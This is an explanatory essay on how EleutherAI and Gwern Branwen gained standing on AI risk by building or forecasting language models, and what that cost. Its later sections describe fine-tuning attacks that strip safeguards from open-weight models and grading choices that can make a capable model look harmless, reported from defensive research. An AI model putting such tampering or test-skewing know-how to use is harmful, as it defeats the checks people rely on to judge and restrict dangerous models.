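# Building AI to Be Heard on AI Risk: What Safety-Motivated Outsiders Gained and What It Cost

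## Who the outsiders were and what they built

Between 2019 and 2022, a few outsiders who feared advanced artificial intelligence gained standing among the researchers building it by working on it themselves. Some trained language models and gave them away, along with data and software that other developers could use. One trained no large model but argued in long essays that bigger models would keep getting better. This work also made AI systems more capable, or made capable systems cheaper and easier for others to build, so these outsiders may have sped up the development they were warning about.

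The main cases are EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded on a chat server in July 2020, and Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist. EleutherAI's members joked openly about their position. In a history of their first year, EleutherAI (2021) printed one member's comparison to a Manhattan Project staffed by "random nobodies from the internet", where "atmospheric ignition is the default rather than the unlikely outcome". (Some physicists on the wartime bomb project had worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the air.)

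### The terms

A language model is a neural network trained to predict which words come next in a text. The network is a very large calculation, and the adjustable numbers in it are called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. The resulting values are the model's weights. In practice, the weights are a large file, and anyone who has the file can run, study and alter the model.

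An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. OpenAI did not release its language model GPT-3 this way in 2020. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3* recounts that the company sold access through an online interface and licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft, but published neither the model nor its training data. GPT-3 was then at the frontier, meaning it was among the most capable models in existence.

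The scaling hypothesis is the claim that known methods yield ever more general ability when given more computing power, data and parameters. It grew out of a measurement. Researchers score a language model by its loss, a number for how badly it predicts text on average, and they had found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training gets bigger. Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, worked with the curve for the GPT-3 family:

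L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

L is the loss and C is the computing power spent on training, in petaflop/s-days (one unit is a million billion operations a second for a day). GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times more computing would lower the loss to about 1.24. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by roughly a tenth.

The formula predicts only loss, while the hypothesis is also a bet about what a lower loss would bring. Branwen argued that a model gets the easy gains first, by learning spelling and then which words go together, and that only something like understanding can remove the errors that remain. For example, a weak model writes that a character is alive and ten sentences later treats the same character as dead. Fixing that mistake barely lowers the average loss, because it affects so few words, but a model that never makes it has to keep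 track of the story. Branwen admitted to having found this argument unconvincing for years, something like a magic trick, until the GPT-3 results came in.

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Research on it is a large part of what people in the field call safety work, as distinct from capabilities work. A capabilities contribution is any work that makes AI systems more capable, or makes capable systems cheaper or easier for others to build. A single act can contribute to both kinds of work. When someone publishes a model's weights, safety researchers can study them and companies can build products on them.

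Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds people at most work. They matter to anyone worried about alignment because they indicate how much time is left to solve it. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2024 that between 2005 and 2010 he had put human-level AI somewhere well past 2050. After neural networks began winning at image recognition in the early 2010s, his estimated date came about two years closer for every year that passed. By the time of the interview, he was planning around 2028.

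### Why researchers were not listening

Before about 2020, self-taught writers who warned about AI had little chance of getting machine learning researchers to take their arguments seriously enough to engage with them. These writers usually had no doctorate, no published results and no post at a laboratory. Their subject was also a handicap, because they warned about systems with broad, human-like ability when most AI systems did one narrow task each.

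Even people inclined to worry about AI found the case for fast progress hard to believe. Branwen closely followed the discussion of AI risk on LessWrong, a web forum where much of it took place. He had also read the forecasters Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who held that human-level AI would arrive roughly when computers became powerful enough. Their view struck him then as "magical thinking", because he assumed that the right algorithms would require deep mathematical insight and that more hardware alone would not produce them. A working researcher with no prior interest in AI risk had even less reason to accept the idea.

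GPT-3 did not change this immediately. According to Branwen's essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), OpenAI's paper went online on 28 May 2020 to "no fanfare and much scoffing" because the gains on standard tests looked modest for a model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. In the original essay, Branwen dismissed AI researchers' statements about risk as meaningless. He wrote that researchers cared about "remaining respectable" and would say the same things publicly whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true.

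That is an angry partisan's reading of what researchers were posting on Twitter, and no survey backs it. OpenAI was also a large exception. Several of its leading people believed in scale, and its 2018 charter already said that safety concerns would limit what it published. But when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, citing the danger of misuse, a common response in the press and on Twitter was that it wanted publicity. An unknown blogger was unlikely to get a better reception than a well-funded laboratory.

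Money was another barrier. Training GPT-3 cost about five million dollars in computing, according to an estimate Branwen repeated. An outsider who wanted to show researchers a result at that scale, not just an argument, therefore needed someone to lend the computers.

### The people and the models

In June 2019 Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time, announced that he had trained a copy of GPT-2 at its full size of 1.5 billion parameters, the version OpenAI was withholding. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he reports spending around 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on the project. Google provided the expensive part, time on its specialised TPU chips, for free through a research programme that required no formal qualifications. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July but changed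 his mind after a public argument. In an *Addendum* (2019), he conceded that the copy was much weaker than the original.

Branwen came to the subject as a reader. He had dropped out of computer science as a student, bored by its Java courses, and learned to research and write by editing Wikipedia. He later ran a website of long essays on whatever interested him, living on $12,000 a year, according to the title of Patel's interview. He dated *The Scaling Hypothesis* 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper appeared, but he kept adding to it, and in one passage he notes that a quarter of a year has passed since GPT-3. He thought his pseudonym helped because readers could not place him and dismiss him in advance. He told Patel that the biggest benefit of anonymity was "just that you get a hearing at all".

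EleutherAI began about six weeks after the GPT-3 paper. Leahy still had access to Google's chips, and a conversation on someone else's server on Discord, a chat service, turned to building an open copy of GPT-3. The group set up its own server on 7 July 2020. The founders say they did not expect to get very far. Anyone could join, and there was no formal membership. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that the early participants were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

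A "safety-motivated outsider" is someone who was motivated by concern about AI risk and began without a research post, a doctorate or a place at a leading AI company. The description fits EleutherAI's founding circle better than it fits some others who joined. Jason Phang was a doctoral student at New York University. In the first-year history, Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer, described thinking about AI safety for the first time because of the group. EleutherAI as a group said that safety research had always been a primary motivation, and that outside researchers needed large models they could study.

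Of the other founders, Black is the first author of GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX-20B, two of the group's language models. Gao is the first author of the Pile, the dataset behind the group's models, and of a widely used toolkit for testing language models. Stella Biderman, a mathematician whom a friend brought to the server in the summer of 2020, came to hold the organisation together. Her reasons differed somewhat from Leahy's. According to the group's second history, she had offers from language model companies in 2022 but stayed because she did not think it right to stop working on open-source AI.

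The group first released the Pile, a collection of about 800 gigabytes of varied text, at the very end of December 2020. It had assembled the collection because OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data. On 21 March 2021 it released two GPT-Neo models, which it considered practice runs and had left on hard drives for months. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki built GPT-J-6B, which came out in June 2021. Wang reported that the model performed about as well as a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, one of the smaller GPT-3 models. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the graphics chips for GPT-NeoX-20B free of charge, and the model's weights came out on 9 February 2022. In return, CoreWeave asked for loud thanks, a version of the model that was easier to deploy, and public weights.

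| Model | Date | Parameters | How many times larger GPT-3 was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy's copy of GPT-2 (not released) | June 2019 | 1.5 billion | 117 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, weights kept private) | May 2020 | 175 billion | – |
| GPT-Neo, two sizes | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | 135 and 65 |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | 29 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 9 |

Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability. Leahy's copy of GPT-2 had as many parameters as the original but was far worse at predicting text. Still, the gap in the last column is too wide for that to matter much. EleutherAI's largest model came out about twenty months after GPT-3 and was about a ninth of its size, and the frontier had advanced by then.

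Among publicly downloadable models, however, each of EleutherAI's language models was the largest of its type at release, according to Phang and colleagues. They leave out an earlier 11-billion-parameter model because it did worse than much smaller ones. The lead did not last long. Looking back on December 2022, EleutherAI ranked five public models above GPT-NeoX-20B and two level with it. The largest of these seven was as large as GPT-3.

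By then most of the founding circle had moved on. Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture, an alignment research company, in March 2022. The following month, Conjecture (2022) announced itself as a venture-backed London startup with staff mostly from EleutherAI. It kept its results private by default and said it did not intend to push the frontier of capabilities. Gao joined OpenAI to work on alignment, and Wang joined to work on language models. Biderman rebuilt EleutherAI as a non-profit research institute, which was incorporated in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff. Leahy left Conjecture in 2026 and is US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the danger of human extinction from superintelligent AI.

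The order of these events does not show what caused what. GPT-3 was drawing attention to large models in the same months that EleutherAI was building them, and companies with far more money were reading the same scaling curves as Branwen. Each act should be judged by its counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Did building models win these people a hearing that their arguments alone would not have won? Did the work teach them, or the researchers who used their models, anything they could not have learned otherwise? How much did the releases and the essays speed up other developers, if at all? And could the same people have gained the same benefits with less risk of speeding up others, by publishing later, publishing less, or building something else?

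## How building models won a hearing from machine learning researchers

In interviews in 2022, Leahy described how building models had made machine learning researchers willing to listen to EleutherAI about risk. His account, pieced together from those interviews, starts with people without credentials training a model that works. Other researchers can download and test it, so they don't have to take the builders' competence on trust. Some of them join the builders' chat server to talk about large models and find that people whose engineering they admire also worry about alignment and discuss it as a normal technical subject. A few come to share the worry, and some of those change jobs.

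Training a large model wins researchers' attention only while the skill is rare. In a 2022 podcast for the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open-source software, Leahy said that two years earlier only a few dozen people in the world really knew how to do it, all of them inside large corporations. He estimated that the number had since grown to perhaps a few hundred. Nvidia, Microsoft and Facebook had published software that made the engineering easier, so a trained model was already becoming a weaker credential.

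### The student who copied GPT-2

Leahy first experienced this in June 2019, a year before EleutherAI existed. OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) had described the partial release as an experiment in responsible disclosure. On 6 June Leahy published a technical report on his copy of the full model and a second post, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, which explained in about 11,000 words why he meant to release the model.

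The technical report showed how far a determined amateur could get. Before the project, Leahy had never used Google's TPU chips or a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he recalled that whenever he told the Google team he was short of computing power, they usually gave him more. He had already released his code and two smaller models, one slightly larger than any GPT-2 model then public. He said he would release the full-size copy on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

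Leahy expected OpenAI to ignore or attack him. Instead it got in touch almost immediately, and he talked for about an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. He learned that OpenAI had argued over its decision internally much more than the announcement suggested. Clark also told him about possible dangers of the model and a little about how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy came away grateful but still unconvinced that he should hold the model back.

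Leahy then talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked on AI risk for nearly two decades. He was persuaded by the argument that somebody will eventually build a system that really is dangerous, and that by then researchers need to be used to delaying a release without being ridiculed for it. On this view, overriding another group's safety concern, even a mistaken one about a fairly harmless model, makes that habit harder to establish. On 13 June, in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy announced that he would not release the weights, though he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2.

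By then OpenAI had helped him measure how weak the copy was. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the real GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the copy 109.47, where lower is better. In the *Addendum*, Leahy admitted to the "rookie mistakes" of letting training and test data mix and using measures whose mathematics he did not understand. He doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in February.

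This makes the episode weak evidence that a working model wins respect. Leahy's model did not work as advertised, and OpenAI contacted him before that came out. At the time, he could plausibly claim to have built it and had set a date for releasing it publicly.

The date probably mattered more, since Shlegeris later confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if Leahy had not announced the plan publicly. But the threat was worth answering only because the code, the smaller models and the borrowed supercomputer made it credible. A student who had only written 11,000 words against OpenAI's policy would have had trouble getting a call with three of its staff.

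Two master's students reported in *OpenGPT-2* that they had reproduced many of the GPT-2 results with no prior experience in language modelling. They released their model, reasoning that many others could reproduce the results too and that such models are the best tool for detecting machine-written text. They had a stronger claim to competence than Leahy did, but once they had released the weights, nobody could persuade them not to. OpenAI itself released the full GPT-2 that November. It reported that people surveyed by its partners at Cornell University rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next size down.

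Readers on LessWrong argued about Leahy's motives. One thought that he had changed his mind because important people had treated him with respect, and that withholding a broken model let him feel part of history. Another replied that the most prestigious people he spoke to, those at OpenAI, had failed to persuade him. Leahy's own comment didn't fully match either explanation. He said that learning the copy was weak had made him more inclined to "dump it, apologize and let history take its course", and he called the decision not to release it mostly symbolic, a signal of good faith. A third reader objected that Leahy could have emailed OpenAI privately and given it a few days to answer before issuing an ultimatum.

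Leahy later described himself as the one persuading others, but in 2019 he was arguing for release, and safety researchers convinced him to be careful. He also learned that these people would talk to him, and that access lasted. Three years later he mentioned that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered his messages on Twitter. He said he disagreed strongly with many of Altman's opinions and might never change them.

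### "Street cred"

EleutherAI had working models and a server where people interested in them could gather. Leahy said in 2022 that the group had deliberately made the server a place that respected machine learning researchers and their norms. He said its members had "street cred" because they were machine learning researchers themselves, "not just some dude talking about logical induction". Logical induction, a theory MIRI developed for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, is among the alignment research furthest from everyday machine learning. On the server, Leahy said, alignment was high status and not "some weird thing some people in Berkeley think about".

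He said that five core members had changed jobs as a direct consequence of EleutherAI, and that four of them went into alignment. He also knew professors at several universities who came to the group because of its interest in scaling and left thinking that alignment might be important, though he did not call these results a resounding success.

Leahy's figure of four out of five is a poor measure of persuasion. He did not name the five. If they include the founders, as seems likely, most of the four had started the group partly because they were worried about AI. EleutherAI may have given them useful skills and contacts for working on alignment full time, but it did not have to convince them. The figure also leaves out everyone who stayed in the same job and everyone outside the core. Purohit, the engineer who said the group had first got him thinking about AI safety, is better evidence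 of a changed mind, though he is only one person.

The professors are more interesting because they supervise students and review papers. In his other interview, with the Open Source Initiative, Leahy said he wished a few top professors would consider working on alignment and that "somehow very few are working on this". He guessed that about 200 people in the world were working on how to build a machine that lets its operators switch it off. So whatever the visiting professors came to believe, he had not seen many of their colleagues take up the work.

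All of this evidence comes from the man who set out to win researchers over, and nobody tracked a similar group of researchers who stayed away from the server. Interest in AI risk was also rising during those years among people who had never heard of EleutherAI. A few dozen friendly conversations with competent engineers probably still changed some minds, but nobody knows how many, or whether those people would have changed their minds a year later anyway.

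### Investors and senators

The hearing Leahy got from technology investors is easier to document. In September or October 2021 Nat Friedman, then chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, wrote to EleutherAI to say he loved its work and ask how he could help, and he gave it money. He was also in Germany at the time, and over coffee he asked Leahy whether he had thought of starting a company. Leahy had, and by then he was frustrated with EleutherAI, where volunteers did the enjoyable work but left dull bugs unfixed. He flew to the San Francisco Bay Area to meet Friedman's friends and potential funders from the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

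Conjecture came out of that trip. Its launch announcement listed Friedman among its backers, along with the investor Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison of the payments company Stripe, the cryptocurrency founder Arthur Breitman and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed later that year. The only leading machine learning researcher on the list was Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had gone on to run AI at Tesla. One hiring post on LessWrong attracted so many good applicants that within months Leahy was short of money to employ them.

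Friedman sent that first message in response to an open-source project that had built something difficult, and he probably would not have sent it to someone who blogged about AI risk. But an investor can back a talented founder without sharing the founder's fears, and Leahy was also telling people that existing models could support plenty of profitable, rather boring products. The investment shows that these investors believed in Leahy's team, but it is weaker evidence of what they believed about AI.

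Stella Biderman's appearance before the US Senate shows this gap more clearly. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer invited her to one of his AI Insight Forums, closed meetings where senators heard from people in the field. Her written statement, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, opens with the group's record-sized open models. She wrote that EleutherAI was the only American non-profit with expertise in training very large models. That experience building models had earned her the invitation.

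Biderman used the Senate invitation to ask for public spending on computing for researchers and for legal clarity about training AI on copyrighted text. She called AI safety "a real and pressing issue", but she mainly meant that companies' safety filters are easy to get around and that outsiders cannot inspect closed models. She did not argue that advanced AI might escape human control, the fear that had driven Leahy. She had no obligation to make his case, but without it the invitation was not a gain for the argument about AI risk.

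Her statement also gives an example of the goodwill that building can earn. At a National Academies workshop on AI and mathematics, she mentioned that EleutherAI was reproducing Minerva, a Google model for mathematics that academics could not use. A dozen academics thanked her afterwards. They were grateful for access to a tool, so someone who wanted to talk to them about risk could have started from that goodwill but would still have had to make the argument.

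### What researchers find persuasive

Nobody seems to have tested whether researchers listen more closely to a warning when the person giving it has trained a large model. The closest experiment is a small one reported in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022). Twenty-eight randomly chosen authors from three leading machine learning conferences read or watched introductions to AI risk and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

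The researchers liked blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, the most, followed by a talk by Vael Gates, one of the two experimenters, and an essay by Sam Bowman, who researches language models. They tended not to like the pieces by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which were favourites among effective altruists. In their comments, the researchers asked to hear from AI researchers, wanted empirical evidence, and complained about philosophy and speculation.

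This fits Leahy's idea that technical standing helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of standing, because Steinhardt's posts differed from Carlsmith's essay in content as well as in author. One reader suggested swapping the authors' names to measure the effect of status alone, and Gates replied that they probably lacked the time, money and access to researchers. Other readers pointed out that liking a text is different from being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's series covers AI risk only in its last part, so it may have scored well because readers had to accept very little.

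Gates's own result is a problem for any simple version of the theory, because Gates was not an AI researcher and the talk still did about as well as Bowman's essay. The talk reported what machine learning researchers had said about AI risk in interviews, so it addressed objections the audience held.

Those interviews are the best evidence that researchers will listen to arguments from someone who hasn't built a model. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two big conferences, and presented the standard arguments for worrying about advanced AI. Three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Like Leahy's claims, these are self-reports,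 and people who agree to a long interview about the future of AI are probably more open-minded than those who decline. But Gates asked everyone the follow-up question and published the disappointing answers along with the encouraging ones.

The interviews also help explain what a technical background might add. Only 13 of the 55 researchers who answered the question were potentially interested in working on alignment, and almost all of those 13 said they needed to learn more, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who were not interested said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Someone who trains models for a living is well placed to supply both research questions and examples, and the analysts suggested that a fellow AI researcher might be the best person to talk to sceptics. That person needs to know the field well, which is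 much easier than releasing a record-breaking model.

More recent surveys show wide but shallow agreement. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning training or experience. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concluded that people working on AI safety should start by explaining their concepts better. But concern could just as well lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. About one in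 ten of the people he emailed replied, and those who care about the subject were probably more likely to do so.

His group of roughly ten safety researchers knew less than the others about the harder parts of ordinary machine learning. EleutherAI's members could claim not to have this weakness.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that more than 4,000 AI researchers answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" and only 3% named existential risk. This does not contradict the other survey, which asked researchers whether they agreed with a statement, because a researcher can think that colleagues should be concerned about catastrophe and still worry more about something else. Together, the surveys suggest that most researchers will now agree with the argument when it is put to them, but that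 few count existential risk as their own main worry.

Academics have also changed their view of the people making the argument. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalled that until quite recently most academics dismissed the alignment community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said they were suspicious of it, as you would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Saphra says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Some distrust remains, and much of it concerns habits that EleutherAI partly avoided. Safety researchers often publish on their own forums, cite one another and skip the conferences where other researchers would check their work. When Krueger asked some of them why, one reason they gave was that they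 did not know how to write machine learning papers.

By 2026, many of the people building the most capable models took AI risk seriously. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One of them was Clark, who had talked to Leahy in 2019 and had since left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Writing about the letter that August, the programmer Simon Willison thought people were more worried because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code and cutting OpenAI's running costs. If he is right, people were persuaded far more by what AI systems could do than by discussions on any chat server, which makes it harder to credit EleutherAI with more than a small and early part of the change.

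### What it cost with safety funders

The work impressed machine learning researchers but put off some people who already agreed with Leahy about the danger. He recalled alignment researchers asking why EleutherAI needed to build big models when it could study GPT-2, and challenging him to name three experiments that needed a bigger model. He said he could think of three but felt the researchers were missing the point.

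The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, turned down Leahy's application for money for EleutherAI. According to someone involved in the decision, the fund told him that the group's work "sure mostly seemed like capabilities-research". The fund said it would be interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research instead.

The same person complained that Leahy then told people around EleutherAI a different story, that Open Philanthropy had refused because it did not fund alignment research at such an early, unsettled stage. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, had never considered the application, though one of its employees sat on the fund's committee. This is one side's recollection of a private dispute, but it suggests how much confusion a refusal can cause in a field where funders and researchers all know one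 another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues which found that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation. Being known for speeding up AI is therefore a serious disadvantage in that community.

It was not permanent, however. Open Philanthropy later recommended a grant of $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. Biderman said getting the grant was pleasant and very easy. She and Nora Belrose, who led the interpretability work, spent about half an hour explaining their research and another half hour on what they wanted to do next. Biderman said she had never sensed that the funder disliked EleutherAI.

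The two decisions are consistent. Both funders were willing to pay these people for safety research, but the Long-Term Future Fund was unwilling to pay for building language models. By the time of the grant, EleutherAI also had different leaders and had published interpretability work. The refusal therefore mostly affected the model-building, for which EleutherAI had to get computers from Google and CoreWeave. Those suppliers had no reason to mind if AI advanced faster, which made them uncomfortable backers for a group worried about exactly that.

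### Branwen's route

Machine learning researchers listened to Branwen even though he hadn't trained anything near the scale of GPT-3. He experimented with smaller models and had used GPT-2 to write poetry, but his reputation in AI comes from reading and writing. He followed the blog of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who extrapolated trends in computing power to predict a first generalist system around 2019 and human-level AI by 2030. Branwen also read new deep learning papers daily and noticed that the datasets and models kept getting bigger.

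Branwen thinks other writers missed the trend partly because they had not read the right papers. His main example is a 2017 paper from the Chinese company Baidu showing that performance improves predictably with scale. He says it should have been the most important paper of its year, but it "sort of got forgotten" because it had no immediate use. He also blames researchers for writing papers that present discoveries as the result of insight and leave out the trial and error, so readers underestimate how much depends on having enough computers to keep trying.

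He did not need to build a model for any of this, because his essay made a prediction that readers could check against each new model release. Building credibility this way is slower than sharing model weights, since the evidence takes years to come in. It also suits a pseudonymous writer, who can cite what he wrote in 2020 in place of a degree or an employer.

It is hard to say how far Branwen's influence went. Introducing their interview, Patel said that Branwen had "deeply influenced the people building AGI" (AI with broad human-level ability). Patel knows many of those people, but he named none of them and was promoting his guest. The more tangible rewards came late. Branwen reports that the interview brought in donations totaling six figures over the next few years and offers of housing, and that he began spending much more time in the Bay Area in May 2025, five years after the essay.

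His audience had also come for his views on AI capabilities. The essay argued that larger models would keep improving, which many AI developers were glad to hear and could act on. Nothing in the interview suggests that they paid as much attention to his worries about where that would lead. Much like EleutherAI, he ended up with a reputation for being right about capabilities, but his influence on what people thought about risk was much less certain.

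He told Patel that people who are neither in a few key roles nor at a leading laboratory have an influence that "rounds off to 0". He advised them to write more, so that future models would at least train on their writing.

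## What hands-on work taught, and what research the released models allowed

The alignment researchers who told Leahy to make do with GPT-2 were asking what a bigger model was for. EleutherAI's defenders tend to answer both that people who train a large model learn things that readers of papers do not, and that researchers outside the big companies cannot study large models properly unless somebody releases the weights. These claims need separate evidence, because a group could train a model, learn from it and keep it private, and a researcher can learn a lot from downloaded weights without having trained anything.

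### What the builders learned

When asked to "name three experiments," Leahy said that people should "just really stare at these things" and see what turned up. He compared reading a machine's handbook with running the machine, and said that most of his knowledge and his competitive advantage came from the time he spent building models. His claim is about tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a task and have trouble getting from reading.

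Tacit knowledge is hard for others to check. Leahy's most specific example was that anyone who studies the inside of a neural network finds a great deal of structure, so these networks are not the black boxes people take them for. That matters for alignment, but it could also be learned from GPT-2, in which researchers were already finding structure by 2020.

EleutherAI's accounts of training GPT-NeoX-20B are more informative because they list what went wrong and what surprised the team. EleutherAI recalled that the network connecting the servers took two weeks of trial and error to set up. The team had also forgotten to plan storage for the checkpoints, copies of the half-trained model that it wanted to keep for later study. Someone had to move the files by hand before the disk filled up, and the run crashed more than once because nobody did. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) also admit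 in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that a coding error gave each layer two separate normalisation steps instead of the intended shared one. They noticed too late to restart, though smaller tests suggested that the error made no difference.

The biggest surprise was that the model kept improving. Developers at the time usually trained on each document once, and one pass over the Pile came to roughly 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that point the loss on text held back for testing was still falling, so the team started a second pass, and the loss kept falling. EleutherAI says it stopped at 400 billion tokens, but the settings in the technical paper, 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, come to about 470 billion.

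Looking back, EleutherAI called this the first hint of the "Chinchilla" result, which DeepMind published a few months later. DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. EleutherAI did not recognize this at the time, and Black and colleagues' paper discussed the falling loss mainly as evidence that repeated text does little harm. One run could not show whether more text was improving the model or repetition was just not hurting it. DeepMind settled the question by training and comparing hundreds of models of different sizes, and its results were public.

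Other lessons were about measurement. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. The recommended way to grade it is to check which letter, A to D, the model gives the highest probability. EleutherAI tried comparing the probabilities of the written answers instead, a change that a person taking the exam would hardly notice. Scores rose about as much as they did when going from a model with 6.7 billion parameters to one with 175 billion.

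The team also misjudged its own model. Its announcement claimed that GPT-NeoX-20B did worse than a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta on two standard tests, LAMBADA and HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene). EleutherAI later said the claim was false and blamed a bug in the code that merged the model's files. The corrected figures support this only for LAMBADA, where GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.0% against 70.9%. It still scored lower on HellaSwag, with 53.5% against 55.4%, a gap that Black and colleagues called "largely inexplicable".

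The team's lessons about measurement matter more for safety than those about networking, storage and training length, which mostly help with training the next model. Companies and governments rely partly on tests to decide whether a model is dangerous. If a small change in grading can matter as much as a 26-fold difference in size, a badly designed test can make a capable model look harmless. Black and colleagues also warned against drawing conclusions about a test from one model. Earlier work had found that showing GPT-3 a few worked examples did not help it on MMLU, but the examples did help GPT-NeoX-20B and Meta's models.

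However, researchers can learn how fragile tests are without training a model. They only need to run one and see the probabilities it assigns, which OpenAI's paid interface partly allowed. Black and colleagues say they could not afford to run the tests with worked examples on GPT-3. That is an argument for cheap access to models, but it gives little support to Leahy's claim about what builders learn.

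### An experiment that needed builders

Leahy's claim is stronger for experiments that study training itself. In the best example, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch to test a way of making open-weight models safer. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and Biderman had the original idea.

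Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to scramble what it has learned about a subject, but attackers had usually been able to undo such measures within several hundred steps of extra training. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would resist this tampering better if its training data had never covered the subject. To run the experiment safely, they chose biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

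Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The strictest version removed all of these, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small language model, which selected the ones to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The resulting models each had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. They had the same design as one of the Pythia models, which EleutherAI had built for research.

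The researchers then attacked the models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best protections added after training. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge limits to this protection. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, and none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who combined this with extra training. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, so an attacker who can manage 100 training steps can probably manage many more. They suspect the main obstacle would be getting good training text, since the biology test and its companion datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge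 but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text.

The grading method mattered here too, as it had in EleutherAI's earlier work. Always picking the longest answer on the biology test scores 46%, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that models could guess without reading them, and also scored the text of each answer separately. Some attacks that seemed to recover the missing knowledge on the multiple-choice version failed under the separate scoring, so the usual grading alone would have made the filter look weaker than it was.

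Nobody could have run this experiment on somebody else's finished weights, so it is good evidence that safety research sometimes needs people who can train models. It is weaker evidence for training GPT-NeoX-20B in 2021, because by 2025 many groups could train a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and EleutherAI's experience was helpful but no longer rare. The experiment also addresses a danger that open releases help to create, although O'Brien and colleagues think filtering could make private models safer too.

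### What outsiders could do with weights

Most safety researchers do not train large models, so the question for them is whether they can examine the internals of one. A company that sells access over the internet lets customers send and receive text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely next words. Between input and output, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers read these numbers and often change them to see how the output changes. To do this, they need the model's weights or a company willing to run the experiment for them.

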